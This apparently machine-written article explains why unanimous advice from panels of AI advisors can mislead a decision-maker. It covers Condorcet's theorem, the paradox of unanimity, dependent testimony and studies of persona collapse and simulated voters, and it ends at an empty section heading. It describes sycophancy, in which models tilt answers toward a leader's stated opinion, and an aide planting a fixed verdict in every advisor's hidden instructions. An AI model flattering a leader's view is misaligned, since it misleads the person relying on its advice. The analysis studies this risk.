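# Simulated unanimity among AI advisors to a single decision-maker

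## What a panel of AI advisors is and why its members might agree

"Three men make a tiger" is a Chinese proverb about how readily people believe a false report once enough others repeat it. It comes from the *Zhan Guo Ce*, a collection of political anecdotes set in the Warring States period (475–221 BC). In the Chinese Text Project's *龐蔥與太子質於邯鄲* (roughly, "Pang Cong and the crown prince go to Handan as hostages"), Pang Cong, an official of the state of Wei, is about to leave with the crown prince for Handan, the capital of Zhao. He asks his king whether he would believe one man who reported a tiger in the marketplace. The king says he would not, but that two men would make him wonder and three would convince him. Pang Cong replies that there is plainly no tiger in the market, that Handan is much farther away than the market, and that more than three men will speak against him once he has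 gone. The king promises to judge for himself. People slander Pang Cong anyway, and when the prince's time as a hostage ends, the king refuses to see Pang Cong.

The king's rule is reasonable when the reports are independent. Three townspeople who had each seen the tiger in the market would be good evidence, but three who had heard about it from the same stallholder would be worth about as much as one. The king should ask where each speaker got the story instead of counting speakers, because Pang Cong's enemies share a motive and he cannot easily check what they tell him about a man in another country.

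People who consult AI systems can now run into the same problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes users who put a question to several models, or to the same model repeatedly, in effect consulting a panel of advisers. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce written answers. When all the answers match, the user may take the agreement for independent confirmation.

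### Terms

The decision-maker is the person who hears the advice and decides, such as a minister or a chief executive. If the AI systems also act on that person's behalf, the person is usually called the principal. A panel is two or more AI outputs that the decision-maker sees as coming from separate advisors. It is unanimous when every member gives the same verdict. A persona is a role that someone instructs a model to adopt, such as a finance director or a rural voter.

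Some AI tools work in parallel but are not panels in this sense, because they return a single answer and the user sees no agreement among advisors to be impressed by. OpenAI offers a feature, in beta on GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, in which a lead agent hands parts of a task to subagents and merges their work into one response. Google's Deep Think mode, which Doshi (2025) announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, explores several hypotheses at once inside a single model.

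Two advisors are independent if, given the true answer, the verdict of one carries no information about the verdict of the other. Suppose there is no tiger, but the first man reports one. His mistake doesn't make the second man more likely to report one too if the two looked separately, but it probably does if they drink together. Independent advisors can still agree nearly all the time because each is good at finding the truth. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether advisors are independent, and as Sasahara and colleagues observe, a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether all its members are right or all are wrong.

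A common cause is anything that pushes several advisors toward the same answer whether or not that answer is true. Simulated unanimity occurs when all the advisors on a panel seem to agree independently but actually agree because of a common cause. "Simulated" refers to the independence, since the advisors' outputs do match.

### Four kinds of panel

The simplest panel consists of repeated answers from one model. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends running one prompt several times and comparing the outputs, because inconsistencies could indicate hallucination (text that reads well but is false). Agreement between the outputs doesn't prove that they are correct, since a model can make the same mistake on every run.

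In a second kind of panel, one model plays several roles. *Using an AI "Council" to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making* (Toback, 2026), an article on a Duke University site, provides a prompt for ChatGPT to simulate a council of six: an analyst, a skeptic, an evidence checker, an advocate for students and users, an implementation lead and a synthesizer. Toback discloses that ChatGPT wrote most of the article. Every role must raise at least two objections before the synthesis, and according to the article, instant agreement is a sign that the prompt "probably is not adversarial enough". This rule can bring up points the user had missed. But the model will produce the required objections whether the plan is good or bad, so their disagreement is no better evidence of separate judgment than agreement would have been. In the introduction, Toback wonders whether the council's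 members might all be "biased and bad".

Businesses use personas in the same way. One sample prompt in Anthropic's guide addresses Claude as a company's mergers advisor, and another addresses it as the company's data protection officer. A manager who used both on one decision would have a small panel. Engelland (2026), in *AI as executive advisor*, describes two personas built by Zafar Khan, a colleague at Thomson Reuters: Adrian Vance, with the outlook of a chief technology officer, and Elara Hunt, with that of a chief financial officer. Khan gave them news of a $9.5 billion acquisition by the manufacturer Eaton. The Vance persona argued for owning the cooling equipment that AI data centers need, while the Hunt persona questioned whether the price made sense. The Vance persona also draws on engineering post-mortems and the Hunt persona on earnings transcripts and securities filings, so their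 disagreement may come as much from their sources as from their roles.

Panels can also combine models from several developers. Microsoft offers customers in an early-access programme a mode called Model Council in Researcher, the research agent of its Copilot assistant. Researcher puts the same question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic, keeps both reports in full, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, so that the user can choose between them or combine them "with higher confidence". A separate judge model writes the summary, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). A reader who opens only the summary therefore relies on one model's opinion of whether the other two agree. The same announcement introduced Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves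 it. Because the reviewer works from the draft, its approval is not an independent answer to the question.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has a product also named Model Council. It runs a question on three models, and another model merges the results into one answer, adjusting for conflicts, as Design Compass reported in *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026).

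Combining different models modestly improved code review in tests of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. On 219 proposed changes to open-source software, a GPT model and a Claude model together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best arrangement of a single model at the same budget, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The cheapest version of the service uses four reviewers and a vote, so a bug that only one reviewer spots can fall below the threshold for publication. The vote spares programmers many false alarms, but a minister whose software filtered advice the same way might never learn that one advisor in four had objected.

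Simulated stakeholders, finally, are personas that stand in for people whom the decision would affect. One example is the student advocate in Toback's council, for which the model is prompted to describe what survey results may feel like from a student's perspective. No student takes part. These personas can run on one model or on several. Unlike a finance persona, whose analysis the decision-maker can check against the accounts, a simulated student or voter appears to report what a group of people wants, which only those people can confirm. How closely such personas match real respondents has to be measured.

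### Five reasons for agreement

Suppose a minister must decide whether to close a border after reports of a contagious disease on the other side. The minister asks five AI advisors, and all five favor closing it.

The advisors may agree because the right answer is easy to find. If the neighboring government has confirmed a large outbreak in the border town, and hundreds of people cross from there each day, any competent advisor might favor closure. Sasahara and colleagues point out that agreement can be common on easy questions even when advisors are independent. The minister would be right to act on the shared advice, although the last four advisors would have added little to what the first one said.

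But the members may share a model, or their models may have learned from the same text. Suppose the five are an epidemiologist, a trade official, a lawyer, a general and a village mayor, all personas of one model that greatly overestimates how easily this disease spreads. That error will affect the lawyer's reasoning about proportionality as well as the epidemiologist's forecast. Using five models from five developers would weaken this cause of agreement but not remove it, because training data overlap and some models are derived from others. Sasahara and colleagues add that individually reliable advisors can fail together without any of them malfunctioning.

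Advisors can also agree on a wrong answer because they read the same documents. Suppose the minister's staff attach the same folder to every query, and most of the documents in it take their case count from one early report by a border post. If that count is ten times too high, five quite different models, or five human experts, could reason soundly from it to the same bad recommendation. Corporate Board Member's *Beware 'AI Think'*, an article for company directors, warns that AI tools echo whatever claim appears most often in the articles they review. Its evidence does not fit the warning well, because five leading AI platforms gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions. Those results may show that the tools are unreliable, but not that they agree.

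The advisors may also agree because the leader has already expressed a view. The minister may have typed, "I mean to close the border on Friday. Is that the right call?" If each model leans toward the user's opinion, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy, that one message moves all five answers in the same direction. Engelland gives the example of the chief executive of the South Korean game company Krafton, who went looking for agreeable advice on avoiding a $250 million payout to a studio the company owned. A senior colleague warned that firing the studio's founders would not cancel the debt and would invite a lawsuit. The chief executive turned to ChatGPT, got a detailed plan for a takeover, followed it and lost in a Delaware court. The case is weak evidence that models adapt to leaders, because it involved only one AI advisor and the chief executive had asked how to reach a goal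 rather than whether the goal was wise. It is better evidence that a leader who dislikes one advisor's answer can now find another advisor within minutes.

The last possibility is that one person controls all the advisors. An aide who maintains the minister's software could add a line to the hidden instructions of all five, telling each to treat closure as settled policy. The aide would only have to edit a file, whereas Pang Cong's enemies had to talk to the king one by one. A developer can also have this kind of control. Corporate Board Member describes how the answers of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, changed sharply after Musk intervened. Such a change affects every persona that runs on that model, but not other developers' models. Someone still decides which models go into a mixed panel, though. For example, an administrator at a Microsoft customer must allow access to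 Anthropic's models before anyone in the organization can use Claude in Researcher.

These causes can act together, and the minister would see the same five recommendations whichever were at work. The minister's question is also only partly factual. Later case numbers may help to settle whether closure would slow the disease, but the minister must also judge whether slower spread is worth separating families who live on both sides of the line. That judgment depends partly on what the minister values. The advisors can agree about it too, but their answer can't be tested against case numbers.

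### The chain of claims

The case for worrying about simulated unanimity is a chain of five claims, each with its own evidence. Evidence for one claim does not support the next.

1. Panels of AI advisors agree for reasons other than the truth. Measurements of models bear on this, and so do incidents in which one change moved many answers at once.
2. People take such agreement as confirmation. Only experiments on people can show it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, separate two ways in which a group sways a person: informational conformity, where the person assumes that the others are more likely to be right, and normative conformity, where the person goes along to win acceptance or avoid social costs. They also cite a study whose participants treated AI as a search tool and did not read agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability, so this claim is open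 to real doubt.
3. Leaders are at least as exposed as other people. Experiments such as Tsuchiya and Baba's recruit participants online, and few ministers sign up. Experience and a staff of human advisors might protect a leader. The power to choose and dismiss advisors might do the opposite.
4. Repeated exposure alters a leader's values as well as factual beliefs. A minister who wrongly accepts a case count has made a mistake about the world. A minister who, after two years of unanimous panels, gives less weight to divided families than before has changed in another way, and a single session in a laboratory can hardly detect it.
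5. Defenses work. A rule that every panel must include models from different developers is one candidate, and it needs testing against each cause of agreement separately. In the minister's case, five models from five developers would still all read the same folder.

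## What agreement proves in theory

The usual argument for consulting several advisors rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If the members of a panel judge independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority of a panel of three or more is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. When each advisor is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time on a panel of three, 83.7% on a panel of five, and 93.8% on a panel of fourteen, with a coin toss to settle ties.

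The members need not be equally accurate, but they must do better than chance. If they do worse, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Independence matters just as much, because three of five independent advisors must each make a mistake before the majority is wrong, while five personas of one model can all be wrong because of a single shared mistake.

### Five advisors and a border

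Condorcet's theorem gives the probability that a majority will be right before the votes are known. The minister in the border example already knows that all five advisors favor closure, and wants to know how likely they are to be right. The factual part of that question is whether closing the border would prevent an outbreak. Suppose the minister thought there was a 50% chance that it would before asking the advisors, and that each advisor is right 70% of the time, whether or not it would.

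Such an advisor recommends closure with probability 0.7 if closure would work and 0.3 if it would not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, one recommendation multiplies the odds that closure would work by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Five independent recommendations multiply them by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which raises the probability from 50% to 98.6%. If the five are copies of one source, only the first recommendation changes the odds, and the probability rises only to 70%.

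The minister will rarely know which of these panels it is. Let *c* be the probability that a common cause is at work. Let *a* be the probability that this cause makes the whole panel recommend closure when closure would work, and *b* the same probability when it would not. After *n* advisors, each right with probability *p*, have all recommended closure, the probability that closure would work is

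T / (T + F), where

T = (1 − c)pⁿ + ca

F = (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ + cb

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five repeat one source, which is right 70% of the time. Then *c* is 0.1, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3, and a unanimous "close" is 87.3% likely to be right. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that an aide has fixed the answer as "close" whatever the truth. Then *c* is 0.05, *a* and *b* are both 1, and a unanimous "close" is 80.0% likely to be right.

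| What the minister believes about the panel | Five agree | Twenty agree |
|---|---|---|
| All members are independent | 98.6% | above 99.999% |
| All members are copies of one source | 70% | 70% |
| 10% chance that all repeat one source | 87.3% | 70.2% |
| 5% chance that someone has fixed this answer | 80.0% | 50.4% |

Twenty matching recommendations can be weaker evidence than five because independent advisors of this quality seldom all agree. Five of them are unanimous on about 17% of questions, and twenty on fewer than one in a thousand, whereas copies of one source are always unanimous. When five advisors agree, the probability that they are copies rises from 10% to 39%, and when twenty agree it rises to 99%. The minister is then almost certain to be hearing one source, which supports only 70% confidence. An answer that someone has fixed gives no evidence, so if the minister suspects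 fixing instead, confidence falls back toward the initial 50%. Confidence peaks at three advisors when the minister suspects fixing and at four when the minister suspects copying.

A vote of four to one would leave the minister 92.7% confident, more than unanimity does in either case, because both of these common causes move all five advisors together and a single dissent would rule them out. An aide who understood this would therefore leave one dissenter in place.

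### The paradox of unanimity

Researchers call this effect the paradox of unanimity. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) introduces it with a Roman pot found in Britain that was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is right 70% of the time. But the makers of 1% of pots added large amounts of the element, and the test is positive on those pots 90% of the time, wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. Each further positive result makes it more likely that the maker added the element, and confidence falls toward 50%.

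Where confidence ends up depends on the kind of hidden failure. If 80% of the adulterated pots came from Britain, confidence would settle at 80%. If the test remained slightly informative about those pots, confidence would fall for a while and then climb again as results accumulated. Some AI panels may behave this way. If five models all lean toward the minister's stated view, but slightly less when it is wrong, their answers still carry some information, though it would take a great many such models to extract it.

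Police line-ups give a more worrying example. Gunn and colleagues use experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. These rates of bias are assumptions, but Gunn and colleagues suspect that the real rates are higher.

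They also use the argument to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges found him guilty. In their model, with plausible error rates, the probability of guilt falls as the vote nears unanimity. But the Talmud passage they quote gives a different reason for the rule: the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The rule may have made statistical sense even if nobody adopted it for that reason.

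Extra agreement can also be useless without being suspicious. Cryptographic software checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. Enough repetitions would in theory make the chance of a mistake arbitrarily small, but Gunn and colleagues point out that it can't fall below the chance that a memory error has disabled the test. A long run of passes is still not suspicious in itself, because a real prime passes every time. Similarly, unanimity counts against a panel only if honest, independent members would sometimes have disagreed.

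### How often independent advisors should disagree

Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often that should happen. They call a panel visibly split when at least two advisors take each side, because a single error could account for a lone dissenter. For *n* independent advisors who are each right with probability *p*, and with *q* standing for 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p)

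The two subtracted terms cover panels with at most one correct member and panels with at most one mistaken member. Twenty advisors who are each right 90% of the time split visibly on about 61% of questions and are unanimous on only about 12%, even though their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. A user therefore has no reason to think that a split means something has gone wrong with such a panel, but has some reason to ask why if it never splits.

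Sasahara and colleagues propose using this figure as a baseline. If a panel splits less often than independent advisors would, and neither easy questions nor differences in accuracy explain the gap, they call the gap a dissent deficit and treat it as evidence of dependence. They simulated panels of fourteen advisors, each right 70% of the time. Independent panels should split on about 95% of questions. Mildly correlated panels split on 82.5%, and more strongly correlated ones on 63%, about as often as a panel of six or seven independent advisors. All fourteen advisors were wrong together about once in 2,000 questions with mild correlation and once in 66 with strong correlation, compared with once in twenty million for independent advisors.

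However, independent advisors can also have a low split rate. One possible reason is that many of the questions are easy. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy, and fourteen independent advisors each have a 51% chance of getting a hard question right and an 89% chance of getting an easy one right. Their average accuracy is 70%, but they split on 73% of questions, instead of the 95% expected if all the questions were equally hard. Unequal ability can have a similar effect in a small panel, because one weak member may often be the only dissenter, and the definition doesn't count a lone dissent as a split. The user may also have underestimated the advisors' accuracy or seen too few questions. Correlation also doesn't always reduce splits. Sasahara and colleagues construct a correlated panel of four that splits on 40% of questions, while independent advisors of the same accuracy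 would split on 26%.

Difficulty matters in another way when a user asks one model the same question several times. Sasahara and colleagues note that if the prompt and settings stay the same, the runs are independent draws with a fixed probability of being right on that question, so the formula holds exactly. But the user does not know that probability. A model that is right on 70% of questions overall might answer those questions correctly on nearly every run and the other 30% wrongly on nearly every run. Five matching runs would then leave the user about 70% confident, just as five copies would. The user can't tell from the split rate which kind of question it is, because the formula gives the same result when *p* and *q* are swapped.

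The minister could not have used the dissent deficit on the border question anyway, because showing that a panel splits too rarely requires many questions and an estimate of the advisors' accuracy on them. Sasahara and colleagues have not yet validated the method on real panels.

### How many advisors a panel is worth

Advisors often give numbers instead of verdicts. Suppose the minister asks *n* models to forecast next month's cases and averages the answers. Each forecast has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *m* independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

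m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of advisors. If ρ is 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.9. No panel with that correlation, however large, is worth more than two. If ρ is 0.2, five forecasts are worth 2.8 and the limit is five. The correlation between real models has to be measured. The formula also assumes that the forecasts are right on average. If every model's forecast is twice the true figure because the staff gave them all the same faulty report, the average will also be twice the true figure.

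The formula does not apply exactly to majority votes. The variance of an average depends only on the individual variances and the correlations between pairs, but whether a majority is right depends on how mistakes are distributed across the whole panel. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of three advisors who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on half of the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on the remaining 20%. The correlation between any two is about 0.52, so by the formula they are equivalent to about 1.5 independent advisors. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent advisors.

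When the same three advisors all agree, they are right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for three independent advisors. When they split two to one, the majority is always right. A decision-maker who knew only that the panel's majority had a good record would trust it most when it was unanimous, even though that is when it is least reliable.

The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to Sasahara and colleagues, such extensions show that dependence changes the reliability of a majority and can erode the gains from independence. If there is a 10% chance that all members of the minister's panel repeat one source, a majority of five is right 82.3% of the time instead of 83.7%. No matter how large the panel is, its majority can't be right more than 97% of the time, because a tenth of the time it is only as accurate as that source.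 That is still far better than consulting a single advisor. But when twenty members of this panel all agree, the probability that they are right is only 70.2%.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

The minister may have no estimate of any correlation but may know how the advisors reached their opinions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when that knowledge makes numbers irrelevant. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose the minister has already heard one advisor, X, endorse a claim. Hearing Y endorse it as well multiplies the odds by

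P(Y endorses, given that X endorses and the claim is true) / P(Y endorses, given that X endorses and the claim is false)

A slavish follower always endorses what X endorses, whether it is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same holds if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". He concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members follow one another.

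Y's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if, even after X had endorsed it, Y was more likely to endorse it if it was true than if it was false. Y could meet this condition by witnessing the event separately, or by testing X's reasons against objections that X never considered. The reviewing model in Microsoft's Critique mode could meet it in the second way, although it works from another model's draft. Suppose the first model's drafts are right 70% of the time, and the reviewer approves 95% of the correct drafts and 60% of the wrong ones. Its approval raises the probability that a draft is right from 70% to 79%. Agreement from an independent model that was also right 70% of the time would have raised it to 84%.

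Goldman rejected a suggestion from the philosopher John Pollock that one might presume independence until evidence turns up against it. Even if two specialists have never influenced each other, Goldman replied, the same third expert has very often influenced both. This objection applies at least as strongly to models that learned from overlapping text.

In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady argues that followers can add evidence because they may have chosen well whom to follow, though he accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* ("Disagreement and deference to experts"), give the example of people who simply repeat a meteorologist's forecast. They may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that the meteorologist deserves it. Alexandra (2014), in a review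 of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues, their choice of those colleagues over the dissenters would still be some evidence in the colleagues' favor.

Alexandra is less convinced when Coady extends the argument to rumors. Coady reasons that people tend not to pass on stories they find implausible, so a widespread rumor is one that many people have found plausible. On this view, a third report of the tiger is worth having even if all three men heard about it in conversation. But people who share a false belief will find a false story plausible if it fits that belief. Research on workplace rumors did find that they tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. Alexandra attributes this to the workplace, where the truth matters to the people talking, several of them can check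 it, and everyone knows who is reliable.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no support. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument using the example of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad first checked the answer, or at least satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, his agreement adds some support for it. If he copied blindly, he formed his belief irrationally, and Lackey argues that this alone explains why his opinion carries no weight. She concludes that neither case requires a special principle about dependence.

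Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. One woman judges by head movements, which are just as reliable. She says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. A bystander should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female, because the millions were bound to agree, even if they discovered the method separately and never met. According to Barnett, one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew both people's methods could say in advance, with certainty, what the one would be given the other.

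This test also shows what the replies to Goldman get right. If nobody knew beforehand whether Chad would find Beth trustworthy, his agreement is new evidence, because it indicates that he did. If everyone already knew that he trusted her, his trust still supports her answer, but his copying it adds no further support. A follower's judgment of the source can therefore count as evidence, but only once, and only if the follower might have judged otherwise.

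Coady's and Lackey's arguments help with some cases of agreement on an AI panel but not others. A persona does not choose the model it runs on, so the lawyer persona's agreement with the epidemiologist persona is no sign that one has vetted the other. When the minister's staff attach the same folder to every query, the advisors do not choose their sources either. If the five models had searched a large library separately and all relied on the border post's report, that would be some evidence for the report, provided they would have been less likely to rely on a bad one. Agreement from a model that summarizes the panel adds nothing if the summary only reflects what the members said. Barnett describes a similar case, in which a student adopts whichever answer is most popular among three friends. She may be more reliable than any of them, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing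 from her.

### Before counting heads

How much a panel's unanimous answer should move a leader depends on how much more likely the panel was to give that answer if it is right than if it is wrong. Knowing how often the members are right helps the leader estimate the first likelihood. To estimate the second, the leader must know what could have produced the same answer even if it were wrong, including who chose the models, what documents they read, what the question revealed about the leader's own view, and who can edit the instructions.

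The chance that someone has fixed the answer limits how confident a leader can be in unanimous advice. If that chance is *c* and the leader began undecided, unanimity cannot justify confidence above 1/(1 + *c*), even if every honest advisor is infallible. When *c* is 5%, the limit is 95.2%. A leader who wants to be 99% sure must first reduce the chance of tampering to about 1%, and asking more advisors on the same system will not do that.

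Advice can also repeat what a leader already knows. If the minister has read the folder, advice based on it repeats evidence the minister has already weighed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who wrongly treats an AI recommendation as independent of their own information. On average, more information never harms a person who reasons correctly. But this person counts the shared evidence twice, so even an informative recommendation can make the decision worse. In the model, a weak AI system does this harm when its information overlaps moderately with the person's own, and a stronger system can make up for it. When the overlap is large, the person does best deciding without AI assistance until the system is good enough to decide alone. Whether people reason this way is a question for experiments.

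None of this arithmetic applies to the minister's other question, whether closure is worth separating families. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their framework to questions with a right answer, and they describe questions of policy fairness as typically normative. Alexandra observes that people treat moral advice differently from expert advice. If someone makes a hard moral choice on the word of a wiser person, others still hold them responsible for it.

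## Measurements of how alike AI advisors are

Researchers have measured how often AI models agree on a wrong answer, mostly using questions that have an answer key. They have also compared large sets of personas with real people.

### One model in many roles

When one model plays every advisor on a minister's panel, the few lines of prompt that distinguish the epidemiologist from the general may change the answers a lot or hardly at all.

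Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested this with 1,144 personas, each built from 26 attributes, including age, country, political leaning and hobbies. They had eight models play every persona. For each persona, each model completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

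They treated each completed questionnaire as a point in a 44-dimensional space and used three measures to see whether the personas fill that space as people do. Coverage is the share of real respondents who have at least one persona no farther away than their *k*-th nearest human neighbor, for a fixed *k*. A measure they call uniformity detects clusters. It equals *P*/(*P* + *Q*), where *P* is the total distance from a set of random locations to the nearest persona, and *Q* is the total distance from an equal number of personas to their own nearest neighbors. It is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 as they bunch together. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which neighboring personas differ.

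| Who answered | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model resembled people on all three measures, a failure that Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers had trained further on literary characters, chose the neutral midpoint for 83.7% of its answers. The personas of MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, varied widely, but almost all of that variation lay outside the range of real respondents. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity, so a minister can't make up for a narrow model by consulting more of its personas.

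The ethical scenarios are closer to what a leader might want advice on. All 1,144 personas of Qwen3-4B gave the same rating to 17 of the 131 scenarios. Political leaning explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in ratings in any model, so making one advisor a conservative and another a liberal would probably have changed little. But there are no human ratings of these scenarios for comparison, and people might also agree on some of them. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most uniform model on personality, used nearly the whole scale on ethics, though its ratings had very little to do with the personas' demographic attributes. A panel like that would often disagree, but the minister would learn little from the disagreement about how a conservative and a liberal differ.

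Personas can also differ too much. When prompts told Qwen3-32B that some personas were high in a personality trait and others low, the average gap between the two groups was 13.7 times the spread within them. Ordinary differences between human groups on such traits are 0.1 to 0.5 times the spread. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people sorted by extraversion would also differ far more than, say, men and women do. But it suggests that a model exaggerates a trait when the prompt names it and the question asks about it. An advisor told to be a hawk and one told to be a dove may therefore disagree on every question, much as the members of Toback's council must object to every plan.

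Most of the eight models were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The larger Qwen models did no better overall than the smaller ones, which gives some reason to doubt that larger models would solve the problem.

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) reached a more encouraging result with seven chat models from seven developers. The models answered 100 questions from real users on topics such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. They answered each question as twenty different personas, described in anything from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Another model broke the answers into separate opinions, and Yao measured how far apart these were in meaning and how many distinct categories they formed.

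Personas widened the range of opinions. When each persona answered once and alone, full biographies yielded 46% more categories than no persona, after Yao adjusted for the number of opinions. On most models, a one-sentence description of the persona's occupation accounted for most of the gain in spread. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably increase the spread further, and on three models it reduced it. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, nor did raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

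Using more personas broadened the range of opinions. Yao divided the twenty personas at random into four groups of five and found that 59% to 82% of the opinion categories in one group had no close match in another. Random halves of the answers from a model without a persona differed by about 30%, so sampling noise explains only part of the difference between groups.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Xiao and colleagues recorded which rating each persona chose, while Yao counted the opinions that came up along the way. The minister's trade official may warn about spoiled food shipments and the general about smugglers' trails, and both may still recommend closure. Roles can therefore help a leader find considerations that a single answer would omit, but the number of personas favoring closure may still reflect only the model's own leaning. Yao also points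 out that a wide range of opinions need not match how common each one is among real people, and that the measures could reward implausible or off-topic opinions.

### Simulated voters and customers

How common each opinion is matters a great deal for simulated stakeholders. Companies already sell such simulations, as Key reported in *It's kind of like magic* (New Statesman, 2026). Aaru, a billion-dollar start-up in New York, predicts elections with AI personas and advertises that its technology has helped select candidates for office. Prime Radiant, an opinion research company, is building a tool for a British mayoral election that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. The Spectator reported in 2025 that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters.

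Businesses use simulated audiences to test ideas they don't want leaked, and Key asks why ministers should not do the same. Secrecy helps a government that is considering an unpopular tax, but it also means that no real taxpayer can say the simulation is wrong. Published figures can mislead too. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a statistic about how many people trust their doctors and nurses, at first without telling readers that it came from Aaru's simulation.

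Some evidence supports the method. Key describes a study led by Lisa Argyle in which GPT-3 received basic demographic details about a person and produced patterns of ideas and attitudes that mirrored those of people with the same background. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, of Princeton University, told Key that researchers have a well-established way to combine synthetic respondents with real ones to get more out of an existing survey. The case is weaker when the simulation replaces the survey. Fintan Smith, a pollster who formerly worked for YouGov, thinks that synthetic respondents could handle a routine market tracker but might fail on anything novel. A minister would most like a preview of the public reaction to novel decisions, such as closing a border for the first time in decades.

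A study led by Shibani Santurkar found that models' opinions did not match those of the American public. Training on human feedback moved them closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and every model represented some groups poorly, including Mormons and widows. In the self-introductions that Xiao and colleagues collected, models mentioned a persona's gender 89% of the time on average and its country 86%, but its social class only 23%. A panel of such personas might look varied while leaving out most differences in social class.

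Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested more directly whether models flatten the differences between groups. They measured how strongly pairs of human groups disagreed in surveys of political opinion, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites, and compared this with the disagreement between personas simulating those groups. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative. For GPT-4o on website ratings, the correlation was −0.37, so the simulated groups tended to be more alike where the real ones were further apart.

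Longer persona descriptions made this kind of problem worse. The researchers recorded the internal activity of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model while it answered as different personas. With only an age and a gender in the prompt, the average distance between personas was 14.38. With the richest descriptions, which added details such as education, decision style and background, it was 5.90. Distances inside a model don't necessarily match differences in its answers, but detailed descriptions also did worse in a marketing test. Personas with only an age and a gender predicted user behavior with 61.8% accuracy on average, compared with 50.7% for the detailed customer profiles experts had written for brands.

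Suppose the minister adds twenty simulated residents of the border region to the panel, and all of them accept closure. Real residents might be just as united, or they might be split between shopkeepers who live off cross-border trade and parents who fear the disease. The minister can use the simulation to identify groups worth asking, such as these shopkeepers and parents, but on the evidence so far can infer little from its unanimity about how they would answer.

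### When different models are wrong together

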